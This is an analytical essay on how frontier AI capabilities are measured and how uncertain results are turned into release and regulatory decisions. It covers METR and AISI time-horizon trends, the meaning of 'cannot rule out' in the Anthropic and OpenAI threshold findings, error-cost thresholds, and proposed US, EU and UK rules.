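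METR has started to test less tidy work, including tasks that depend on judgement, in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This problem may affect hacking less than research, because success in hacking is easier to check.

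The newest models are the hardest to place on the trend line because they solve nearly every task, so the estimate officials care about most is often little more than a lower bound. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR calls its measurements above that length unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's estimate for an early version of Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

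Changing the amount of computing allowed between models would also distort a trend, so AISI keeps the limit of 2.5 million tokens for every model. This limit understates what recent models can do, but without it they succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect individual horizons. If every task takes people half as long as METR thinks, every horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

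An error that affects only the long tasks would be more serious. If horizons appear to rise from one hour to eight in a year, the apparent doubling time is four months. If the eight-hour tasks take people only four hours, the actual doubling time is six months. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks, so nobody can rule out such an error. ErnestScribbler also couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the trend.

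*How to game the METR plot* argues that the steady doubling follows almost automatically from the type of curve METR fits. The curve does turn a few extra solved tasks into a much longer horizon, but the pace of doubling also depends on when companies release models that solve those tasks, so it still reflects progress in AI.

Doubling the length of tasks an AI can do doesn't mean doubling its ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that AI is "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months, when the accurate claim was that it can do software tasks twice as long.

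### How earlier forecasts turned out

People who extended these trend lines have both overestimated and underestimated later results. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen good arguments that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. METR's estimate for GPT-5, released that month, was a little over two hours.

The next year's forecast, by contrast, soon looked too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) explains that by March she thought this was much too low, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. The interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even her revision rested on a rough measurement. The next models also exceeded AISI's hacking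 trends, and they beat Zero Energy sooner than the institute expected.

One forecast was roughly right. According to the Frontier Model Forum, researchers predicted in early 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the programming test, would reach 87% in early 2026. The leading models scored about 80%, and Mythos later scored 93%. But OpenAI found that models had seen some of the test's answers in training, so the forecast could be right about the score and still wrong about programming ability.

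The rate of progress can change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. A doubling time estimated in 2025 may therefore already be too long, so officials should ask for a new estimate at least twice a year.

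### A trend and a prophecy

An accurate summary of AISI's hacking trend could read:

From late 2024 to February 2026, the length of self-contained hacking tasks that the best AI models completed 80% of the time on a fixed computing budget doubled about every 4.7 months. Leaving out any one model gives estimates from 4.1 to 5.0 months. Two later models exceeded this trend. At the same pace, the length would grow about five- to eightfold in a year, but the tests include no task longer than 12 hours.

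Compare that with an invented headline: "By 2030, AI will do a year of a hacker's work on its own." Suppose the 80% horizon was two hours in mid-2026. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is ten doublings away. Ten doublings would end in mid-2030 at 4.7 months each, or in early 2033 at eight months each. Either date depends on AISI's trend holding for tasks about 170 times as long as the longest one used to estimate it.

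## "Cannot rule out": what the phrase says and how it is heard

A trend can suggest when AI models in general will reach a dangerous level of ability, but a company about to release a model has to judge whether that model has already reached it. Since May 2025, companies have sometimes said that they "cannot rule out" this. The phrase usually means the tests didn't settle the question, but some people hear it as an admission that the model is dangerous, and others that nobody has any evidence.

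### Below, above or undetermined

Evaluators may show that a model is below a capability threshold, show that it is above, or fail to show either. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of test. A model that does badly on a "rule-out" evaluation is probably below the threshold. A "rule-in" evaluation is much harder, and a model that does well on it is probably above. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic counted a score under 50% towards ruling the capability out and a score over 80% towards ruling it in. A score in between called for more testing.

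Companies describe the undetermined state in two ways, and each phrase is also literally true of one other state.

| What the tests showed | "We cannot rule it out" | "We have no definitive evidence of it" |
|---|---|---|
| The model is below the threshold | False | True |
| The model is above the threshold | True, but an understatement | False |
| Neither | True | True |

Someone who hears only "cannot rule out" may therefore suspect that the company has found something, and someone who hears only "no definitive evidence" may conclude that there is nothing to find.

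A company may also be unable to rule out a capability because its testing was weak. Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate on a certain kind of task, and a model solves 40% of the tasks it attempts. If it attempted 20 tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 64%, so the model's true success rate could be above or below the threshold. If it attempted 400, the interval runs from about 35% to 45%, and the evaluators can say that the rate is below the threshold. A company that ran no tests couldn't rule anything out either, so "cannot rule out" is informative only if the company also reports how thoroughly it tested.

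### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard, which is a set of protections, not a grade for the model. The protections include filters that monitor conversations and block help with biological weapons, rewards for people who report ways around those filters, and more than 100 controls against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic's policy required these protections if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it.

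The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic science or engineering background obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic measured this help against the tools available in 2023.

Several results had changed since the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Given five attempts at each of the two virology tasks, Opus 4 scored 83% on one, above the rule-in mark, and 72% on the other, between the rule-out and rule-in marks. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte questioned it for three days and reported substantially more risk in certain parts of the process of acquiring a weapon. Its result in the uplift trial described earlier was uncomfortably close to Anthropic's limit. It also scored slightly higher than Sonnet 3.7 on the Virology Capabilities Test, but Anthropic learned little from this because Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten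 the human experts.

Other results were reassuring. Opus 4 still did poorly in some key parts of the process, and the Deloitte specialists thought its errors would have stopped many attackers. Anthropic didn't treat this as enough to rule the ability out. That seems right, since the threshold was about significant help, which a model can give without helping at every stage.

Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold. It called the protections precautionary and said it might remove them if further testing showed they were unnecessary. It was confident that the model didn't need the next level, ASL-4, which concerns help for state weapons programmes.

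The decision to activate ASL-3 is weaker evidence about Opus 4 than it appears. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic decided after launching Sonnet 3.7 that its next most advanced model would get stronger protections, even if the company hadn't yet established that they were necessary. It wanted to be ready early and to practise. An official who knew only about the activation couldn't have told how much of the decision came from test results and how much from planning.

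Anthropic did rule out the need for ASL-3 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, but the contrast between the two models was less sharp than the wording suggests. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks, which Anthropic described as below the rule-in mark, but these scores were still above the rule-out mark. The uplift trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the final one. If the trial's margins are 95% margins, the uplift could have been as high as about 3 times, slightly over the 2.8 times that Anthropic considered acceptable. Deloitte found Sonnet 4 clearly weaker than Opus 4 and much like Sonnet 3.7, so Anthropic may well have been right, but the evidence for "ruled out" was not very strong.

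### OpenAI's "on the cusp" and "no definitive evidence"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "High" threshold for biology, which a model reaches if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (February 2025) still rated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as "Medium", but OpenAI also described its models of that period as "on the cusp" of High.

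"On the cusp" combines a finding that a model is below the threshold with a forecast that a later one won't be. The forecast was useful because it gave officials notice. The finding sounds more precise than it was, since OpenAI would need a very accurate test to know that a model was just under the threshold rather than just over it. OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach the High threshold and that o3 remained below it.

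In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a virtual computer, and chose to treat it as High. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent*, the system card, states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The test results were mixed:

- On virology questions with images, it did no better than earlier models, although all of them beat the average human score.
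- On questions about what had gone wrong in a laboratory procedure, it beat earlier models but scored below the median of 19 scientists with PhDs.
- On ten hard questions that required a thorough search of the literature, it answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5.
- Seven outside experts thought it could greatly help people who already had laboratory experience. They also found errors that could cost a semi-experienced person months.

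OpenAI changed the classification because earlier models were already close to the threshold, and a series of improvements that each looked minor could together carry a model across it. This is a sensible precaution, because a company that waits for one dramatic jump may never see one. But the new label wasn't based on a dramatic finding. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman points out in AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* that the model performed similarly to past models such as o3. OpenAI's *GPT-5* uses nearly the same wording about the company's next major model.

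Google DeepMind reached the opposite conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro, also in 2025. The company reported that the model lacked the dangerous ability because it did "not yet consistently or completely" enable progress through the key stages. A model that helped with most stages most of the time would also fit that description, so readers couldn't tell how far below the threshold Google DeepMind thought the model was.

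### How people heard it

Many reports presented the undetermined state as a positive finding. Nolan's *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk* (2025), in *Fortune*, stated that models in Anthropic's third safety level "meet more dangerous capability thresholds", which Anthropic had expressly not concluded about Opus 4. A month later, the headline of Nolan's *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (2025) presented the model's ability to help with bioweapons as established. The article itself is more accurate. It quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who wrote that the company couldn't "say for sure" that the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, and it reports a colleague's similar statement about the lack of definitive evidence. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) uses "raises" in the headline but "might raise"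 in the first sentence.

OpenAI's staff made this reading easier. In the same series of posts, Barak wrote that "the risk is very real". The two statements are compatible, because a serious chance that a model has a dangerous ability is itself a risk, but the shorter one is easier to remember. The safeguards also made this reading more likely, since people assume a company wouldn't restrict its own product unless it had found evidence of danger.

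The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* comes closer to OpenAI's original statement. It praises OpenAI for choosing the High classification "even without definitive evidence of risk". The only slip is the word "risk", since OpenAI was writing about capability and uplift, specifically whether the model could help a novice.

Other people hear "cannot rule out" as an admission that the worry is speculative. Barak was answering people who thought that the biological risk wasn't real and that models only repeated what a search engine could find. Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, complain that discussion of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has become "fantastical". Their distinction between possible and plausible is a fair objection to "cannot rule out" on its own, because people can rarely rule anything out completely. It is a weaker objection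 to the Opus 4 decision, because Anthropic had evidence that people with the model wrote much better plans. A company can answer the objection by reporting the results that worried it alongside the statement that it can't be sure.

### Whether the tests could have settled it

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reviews the biology tests of eight developers after the release of Opus 4. Its main finding is that a low score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous because the tests leave out so much of the real work. This helps explain why "cannot rule out" became common. Once a model does well on every test designed to rule out an ability, its developer can no longer show that the model is below the threshold, but hasn't shown that it is above the threshold either.

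Some of the tests also poorly matched the problems an attacker would face. In one common test, a model must find errors that the designers inserted into published laboratory procedures, but an attacker could look up the correct procedure. Automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. None of these measures manual skill or access to a laboratory, and the need for both is the main reason sceptics doubt the danger.

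Epoch AI concluded that the tests didn't provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, but that Anthropic was still largely justified in activating ASL-3. These conclusions are compatible because evidence may justify precautions against a danger without establishing that the danger exists.

Four of the eight developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had released no information about biology testing, as far as Epoch AI knew. Outsiders couldn't rule out dangerous abilities in those companies' models either, although none of the four had said so. An official who worries only about models whose makers use the phrase will focus on the companies that test and publish the most.

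Stein-Perlman has made a different criticism, that companies mostly don't explain how they get from their results to their conclusions, or what results would change their minds. For example, OpenAI placed o3 below High without explaining why, even though it matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests. He also objected that Anthropic repeatedly described Sonnet 4 as less capable than Opus 4, which doesn't show that Sonnet 4 is safe.

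This is the more damaging criticism, because it applies even if the tests are good. A company's verdict isn't a finding if no test result would have changed it. Anthropic had at least published some of its thresholds, such as the 50% and 80% for the virology tasks. But it didn't say which tests had decided the outcome, and Stein-Perlman thought some of its thresholds were absurd.

The companies' first reply is that they shouldn't wait for proof. OpenAI acknowledged that its assessments depend on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how somebody would make a weapon, but considered it unacceptable to wait and see whether an attack happened before choosing its safeguards. This is a good answer to anyone who wants proof of danger before a company acts, but it doesn't answer Stein-Perlman, who wants companies to explain the conclusions they have already drawn.

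The other reply is that some details must stay secret. Anthropic withheld details of the attacks it was most worried about, to avoid encouraging anyone to try them, and gave its complete assessment only to its outside testing partners. Epoch AI accepted that some secrecy is justified but noted that companies also leave out harmless details, such as the range of possible scores on a test. A company can keep attack methods secret and still write "we would have ruled this out if the model had scored below 50% on both tasks".

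### What the phrase still does in 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached "Critical", its highest threshold for hacking ability. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In response, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security requirements, extended monitoring to everything the model did as an agent, and arranged for government agencies to test it.

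Less than four weeks later, on 1 September, OpenAI replaced the phrase with a finding, announcing that Astra met the Critical threshold. In tests led by experts, the model had taken over a computer through a hardened browser that opened a file. It had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, again describes the threshold as met.

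The published examples directly demonstrate the kind of ability that the definition describes, but they don't fully match it because they cover one browser and one operating system rather than "many" critical systems. Evaluators in biology can't safely produce an equivalent demonstration, which is probably why their uncertainty has lasted much longer.

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic stated its biology finding more firmly in the executive summary than in the detailed section. The relevant threshold, now called CB-1, is still about significant help to people with basic technical training, though it covers only chemical and biological weapons. In the detailed section, Anthropic wrote that it is difficult to say "with full confidence" whether a model passes this threshold, and that it had conservatively treated earlier models as having passed. It also judged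 that the automated tests supported the view that Mythos 5.1 "may" cross the threshold. In the executive summary, however, Anthropic wrote that the model "has" CB-1 capabilities, so an official who read only the summary would have mistaken an uncertain judgement for a firm one.

The distinction matters less to Anthropic than it did in 2025. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that the company's February 2026 policy puts less emphasis on ruling abilities in or out and more on overall risk. Anthropic also says that once the matching protections are in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is reasonable for Anthropic, whose decision wouldn't change, but other people use its results too. An official deciding how to treat a downloadable model of similar ability, which would have none of those protections,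 still needs to know whether the ability is there.

### What it would take to rule an ability out

To rule an ability out, a developer needs an argument that the model can't do something essential to the harm. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. UK AISI has a template for one as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. An inability argument relies on the reasoning, set out by Barnett and Thiergart, that a model's failure at well-chosen stand-in tasks is evidence that it lacks the dangerous ability.

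The developer can concentrate on a bottleneck, a step that attackers can't avoid or get help with elsewhere. Anthropic did this when it concluded that Mythos 5.1 couldn't replace scarce specialists, which put the model below CB-2, the company's higher threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Its reasons were that the model produced few original ideas, judged strategy poorly and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic held this view "with some uncertainty" and still restricted access to the model's advanced biology capabilities.

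MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence, agreed that the model was probably below CB-2 but identified several weaknesses in the case. The verdict depended heavily on the judgement of what may have been fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. Two of those three rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while the third gave it zero on a scale of 0 to 4. With only three ratings, Anthropic can't tell whether the zero was an outlier or a sign that the model's usefulness depends on who is asking.

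MCNAIR also doubted whether Anthropic had elicited the model's full capability. In a test of designing RNA sequences, Mythos 5.1 had a budget of one million tokens, worth about $50, while the skilled human participants had two to three hours. MCNAIR estimated that the humans had between 2 and 10 times the resources. It recommended that Anthropic raise the token budget or show how the score changes as it grows. A score that stopped rising well below the human level would support the inability argument far better than a single low score.

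Finally, Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of its chemical and biological assessment, although it gave outside testers access to a version of the model to test for some other risks. An outside assessor could review the confidential results and publish a conclusion without revealing hazardous details. This would remove much of the conflict between secrecy and accountability, and an official who hears "we have ruled it out" would have more to rely on than the word of the company that wants to sell the model.

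## Thresholds and yes-or-no answers

Evaluations produce graded results, but the decisions that depend on them are mostly yes or no. A company has to release a model or hold it back, and a government has to intervene or not, even when the company can't tell which side of a threshold the model is on. Turning a graded result into a yes-or-no decision requires a measure, a cut-off on that measure, a margin for error, and a judgement about which mistake would be worse. That judgement is easy to overlook because people often build it into the cut-off or the margin without mentioning it.

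### Weighing the two mistakes

Suppose a government will demand extra safeguards for any model above a certain line. A false alarm means demanding them for a model that is below the line, and a miss means leaving alone a model that is above it. If *p* is the probability that the model is over the line, doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × the cost of a miss. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false alarm. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when:

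*probability of being over the line > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)*

If a miss is 19 times as costly as a false alarm, the government should act when the probability exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + 19), or 5%. Suppose, for illustration, that a false alarm costs $1 billion in delayed benefits and a miss costs $19 billion in damage. At a probability of 5%, acting and not acting each have an expected cost of $950 million. Acting is cheaper at any higher probability.

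A government can therefore be right to act on a model that is probably below the threshold. Given the harm assumed for each kind of mistake, it should act even if the model has only a 10% chance of being above the threshold.

The loss from a miss also depends on how much harm acting would prevent. If the safeguards would prevent only half as much harm, the loss from a miss would halve, and the government should wait until the probability reached about 9.5%. If anyone could already download an equally capable model, restricting this one might prevent very little harm.

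### One score, several answers

Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate on one kind of hacking task, and a model attempts 100 of these tasks. In the last column, we assume that every success rate was equally likely before the test.

| Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Act if the probability exceeds | Act if the model solves at least |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 51 tasks |
| 4 times | 20% | 46 tasks |
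| 19 times | 5% | 42 tasks |
| 99 times | 1% | 39 tasks |

Two governments can agree on the evidence about a model and still make different decisions because they disagree about how bad each mistake would be. If a model solved 44 tasks, a government that considers clearing a dangerous model as bad as restricting a safe one would clear it, while a government that considers clearing a dangerous model 19 times as bad would restrict it.

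More testing allows a smaller margin for error. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the government should act when a model solves at least 7 of 20 tasks (35%), 42 of 100, or 184 of 400 (46%). A model with a true success rate of 40% would trigger action about 75% of the time with 20 tasks but less than 1% of the time with 400, so developers of safe models have a reason to test thoroughly.

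Evaluators can supply the score and estimate the probability. They can also advise on the measure, because how well a set of hacking tasks represents real attacks is a technical question. How much damage a miss would cause is partly a technical question too, though the estimates are poor. But no experiment can determine how many months without a useful medical tool are worth a slightly lower chance of a blackout, or whose losses should count most. Those are political choices, as is deciding which harms to set thresholds for.

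An evaluator who reports only that a model is "below the threshold" makes the political judgement for the official, perhaps without noticing. The evaluator can leave that judgement to the official by reporting the score and the probability, as in "The model solved 44 of 100 tasks, so there is about a 12% chance that it is over the threshold."

### Executive Order 14409

The main American rule of this kind is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for advanced hacking ability and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, makes the decision in consultation with other officials.

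The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model is covered. If it is, developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order expressly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

Under the decision rule, the cut-off for this purpose should be low. A false alarm takes about a month and some staff time from a developer, who can decline to take part. A miss could leave hospitals and banks without early access to a model that attackers will soon be able to use. But a cut-off that suits a 30-day preview would be wrong for a ban, because false alarms would do far more harm. If Congress attached heavier consequences to the same designation, somebody would have to reset the cut-off.

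"Covered" is also narrower than it sounds. The benchmark tests only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological virus would not be covered. An official who heard "not a covered frontier model" might wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

The 30-day period seems to have been set more by compromise than by measurement. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. Evaluators can estimate how long a thorough test takes, but how long a company should wait for one is a political question.

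### Secret lines

The agencies finished the framework by August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the government classified the benchmarks and thresholds. It didn't classify the framework itself but didn't publish it either, although OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The White House still hadn't released it by 10 September (CBS News, 2026). *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued for the records and received 132 pages with nearly everything of interest blacked out.

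The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, while the agencies keep the final decision. It also calls for published criteria for "trusted partners", because nobody can currently check why one company gets early access to a powerful model and another doesn't.

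The criticism is sound, but the remedy solves only part of the problem. The research centres don't depend on AI developers for money, so they have no stake in whether a model is covered. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, so they would be less independent of the NSA, which is part of that department and whose work they would be checking.

The NSA has good reason to keep its test questions secret, as companies do with details of attacks, but less reason to keep the threshold secret. A developer who knows the threshold might aim to score just under it, but many exams work well with a public syllabus, a public pass mark and secret questions. Three of the companies with the strongest motive to exploit the framework have also seen a draft, so secrecy doesn't keep it from them.

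Secrecy also causes problems for other officials. A hospital regulator who learns that a model is "covered" can't tell what the model can do, and nobody outside a small group can check whether the NSA held two companies to the same standard.

An evaluator that can't publish everything can still publish part of its work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions, although Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed important evidence that it couldn't discuss. The NSA could similarly describe the threshold in words, publish the number of models it has assessed, and report how often an outside assessor disagreed.

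### Who sets the line in Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it, though the developer can argue otherwise. The amount of computation is fairly easy to check, but it reveals little about what a model can do.

Developers can sign the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories define measurable tiers of risk, largely in terms of capabilities, and explain which risks they would accept. They also add a safety margin to allow for problems such as poor elicitation. They should go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

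The code therefore asks for a measure, a cut-off and a margin, but lets the company decide how to weigh a false alarm against a miss. The company bears most of the harm from a false alarm, because a delay loses it customers, but other people bear most of the harm from a miss. Suppose a miss does society 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, and the company would bear only a tenth of the harm from a miss but all the harm from a false alarm. For the company, a miss is then only 1.9 times as bad, and it would prefer to wait until the probability reached about 34% instead of 5%. Reputation and conscience may narrow that gap, but a regulator can't rely on them.

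Companies have been responsible for setting thresholds for unacceptable risk since at least the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, where 16 of them voluntarily promised to do so, Computer Weekly reported. In Britain, a committee of MPs now wants the government to take over that responsibility. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety, starting with "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds". The committee concluded that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept.

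Defining thresholds would achieve little without some of the other nine. Britain also has no legal right to test models before release and no power to stop a release, so if the government found that a model exceeded a threshold, it could only ask the company to wait.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* favours settling technical details, including thresholds and evaluation metrics, outside the bill because AI changes so fast. This is compatible with the committee's view only if Parliament keeps the political part of the decision. Parliament could decide, for example, that ministers must act on a 5% chance that a model would greatly help a novice make a known biological weapon, and let specialists choose the tests and update the cut-off. If it delegated the whole threshold, the specialists would also decide how much worse a miss is than a false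 alarm.

On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles for AI to a committee of MPs: human control, transparency, independent verification and "AI for good" (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). They would help a government find out how risky a model is, but none specifies how much risk is too much.

### Who has to prove what

Members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring approval before the release of an advanced model.

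Who bears the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose testing leaves a 30% chance that a model is over the threshold. If the developer needs approval, it has to persuade the regulator, and a regulator who considers missing a dangerous model much worse than a false alarm should refuse. If the model can be sold unless the government blocks it, the government has to make the case, and it may fail with the same evidence.

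A standard of proof therefore implies a judgment about how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. Blocking a model only if it is more likely than not to be over the threshold treats the two mistakes as equally bad. Requiring 95% certainty before blocking it treats a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a miss. Legislators may choose a standard because it is familiar from court cases, without intending that ratio.

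The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. The company would then pay for some of the harm from a missed danger, which would bring its preferred threshold closer to society's, although the draft wouldn't cover harm from deliberate misuse. Most of the draft's measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months. At AISI's estimated pace, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would grow about 14-fold in that time, so it would be better for Congress to define the harm in law and let the regulator set the threshold scores.

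### The search for one number

Many of these difficulties would shrink if a single number could measure how capable a model is. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on companies to agree on limits on AI capabilities, with safeguards required before each increase, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

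During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text. Its log-perplexity, or loss, is the average of −log(probability the model gave to the token that came next), so lower is better. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing major results in mathematics. If these use natural logarithms, as is usual, the three models typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

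Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. He proposed that developers commit not to cross agreed limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He admitted that he doesn't know what the new capabilities will be and that they may not be something anyone is testing for yet. This is the best argument for his limits, since dangerous capability evaluations cover only the dangers somebody has thought of. But it also means nobody can convert a loss of 0.7 into a probability that a model could, for example, help a novice make a virus.

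Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), calling loss an excellent research tool but listing three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises them. Loss doesn't capture what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches them to solve problems and write code. Developers can shift the measured loss by changing how they train the model or format the test. A limit on loss would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

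Kaplan's comparison of loss with an index of overall ability supports the first objection.

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have produced a false alarm by stopping GPT-4.5 and a miss by allowing o3, the more capable model. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In that period, OpenAI went from reporting "at most a mild uplift" in biology to treating its models as High, so a limit on loss would have missed most of the change that biosecurity officials care about.

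Comparing companies is harder still. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. If a word adds 1.2 to the total loss, a model that treats it as one token has a loss of 1.2 per token, while one that splits it into two has an average of 0.6. Measuring loss per letter on the same hidden text would remove this difference, but someone independent would have to hold the text and run the test.

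Anthropic has a commercial reason to oppose a limit, because a simple comparison would put it closer to any limit. Kaplan's figures are still persuasive, since they include OpenAI's own models. They are weaker as a reply to Pachocki, who never proposed using perplexity alone. Loss could be very useful as an early warning that the next model may be able to do things nobody has tested for.

According to oaoage, Anthropic prefers several measures, including overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds figures on how the company oversees its AI agents and allocates computing power. Several measures give more information than one, but they still need a rule for combining them. Suppose three independent measures each have a 5% chance of a false alarm and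 a 90% chance of detecting a model that is over the threshold. If any one of them can trigger action, the chance of a false alarm rises to 14%. If all three have to agree, the chance of a miss rises from 10% to 27%. Choosing between those rules again requires judging which mistake is worse.

### Bright lines and judgement

A fixed numerical threshold is easy to understand and enforce. A company can plan for it, and outsiders can check whether the company crossed it. But a threshold of 50 tasks out of 100 treats a model that solves 49 differently from one that solves 51, even though that difference is within the test's margin of error. A fixed threshold also leaves out anything its drafters didn't foresee.

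Case-by-case judgement can use all the evidence, including experts' impressions and conflicting results, but it is easier to sway than a threshold set in advance. A company losing customers to a competitor will be tempted to decide that a worrying score doesn't count this time, and a minister who wants investment may agree. Without a threshold, nobody can easily show that the company or the minister made an exception.

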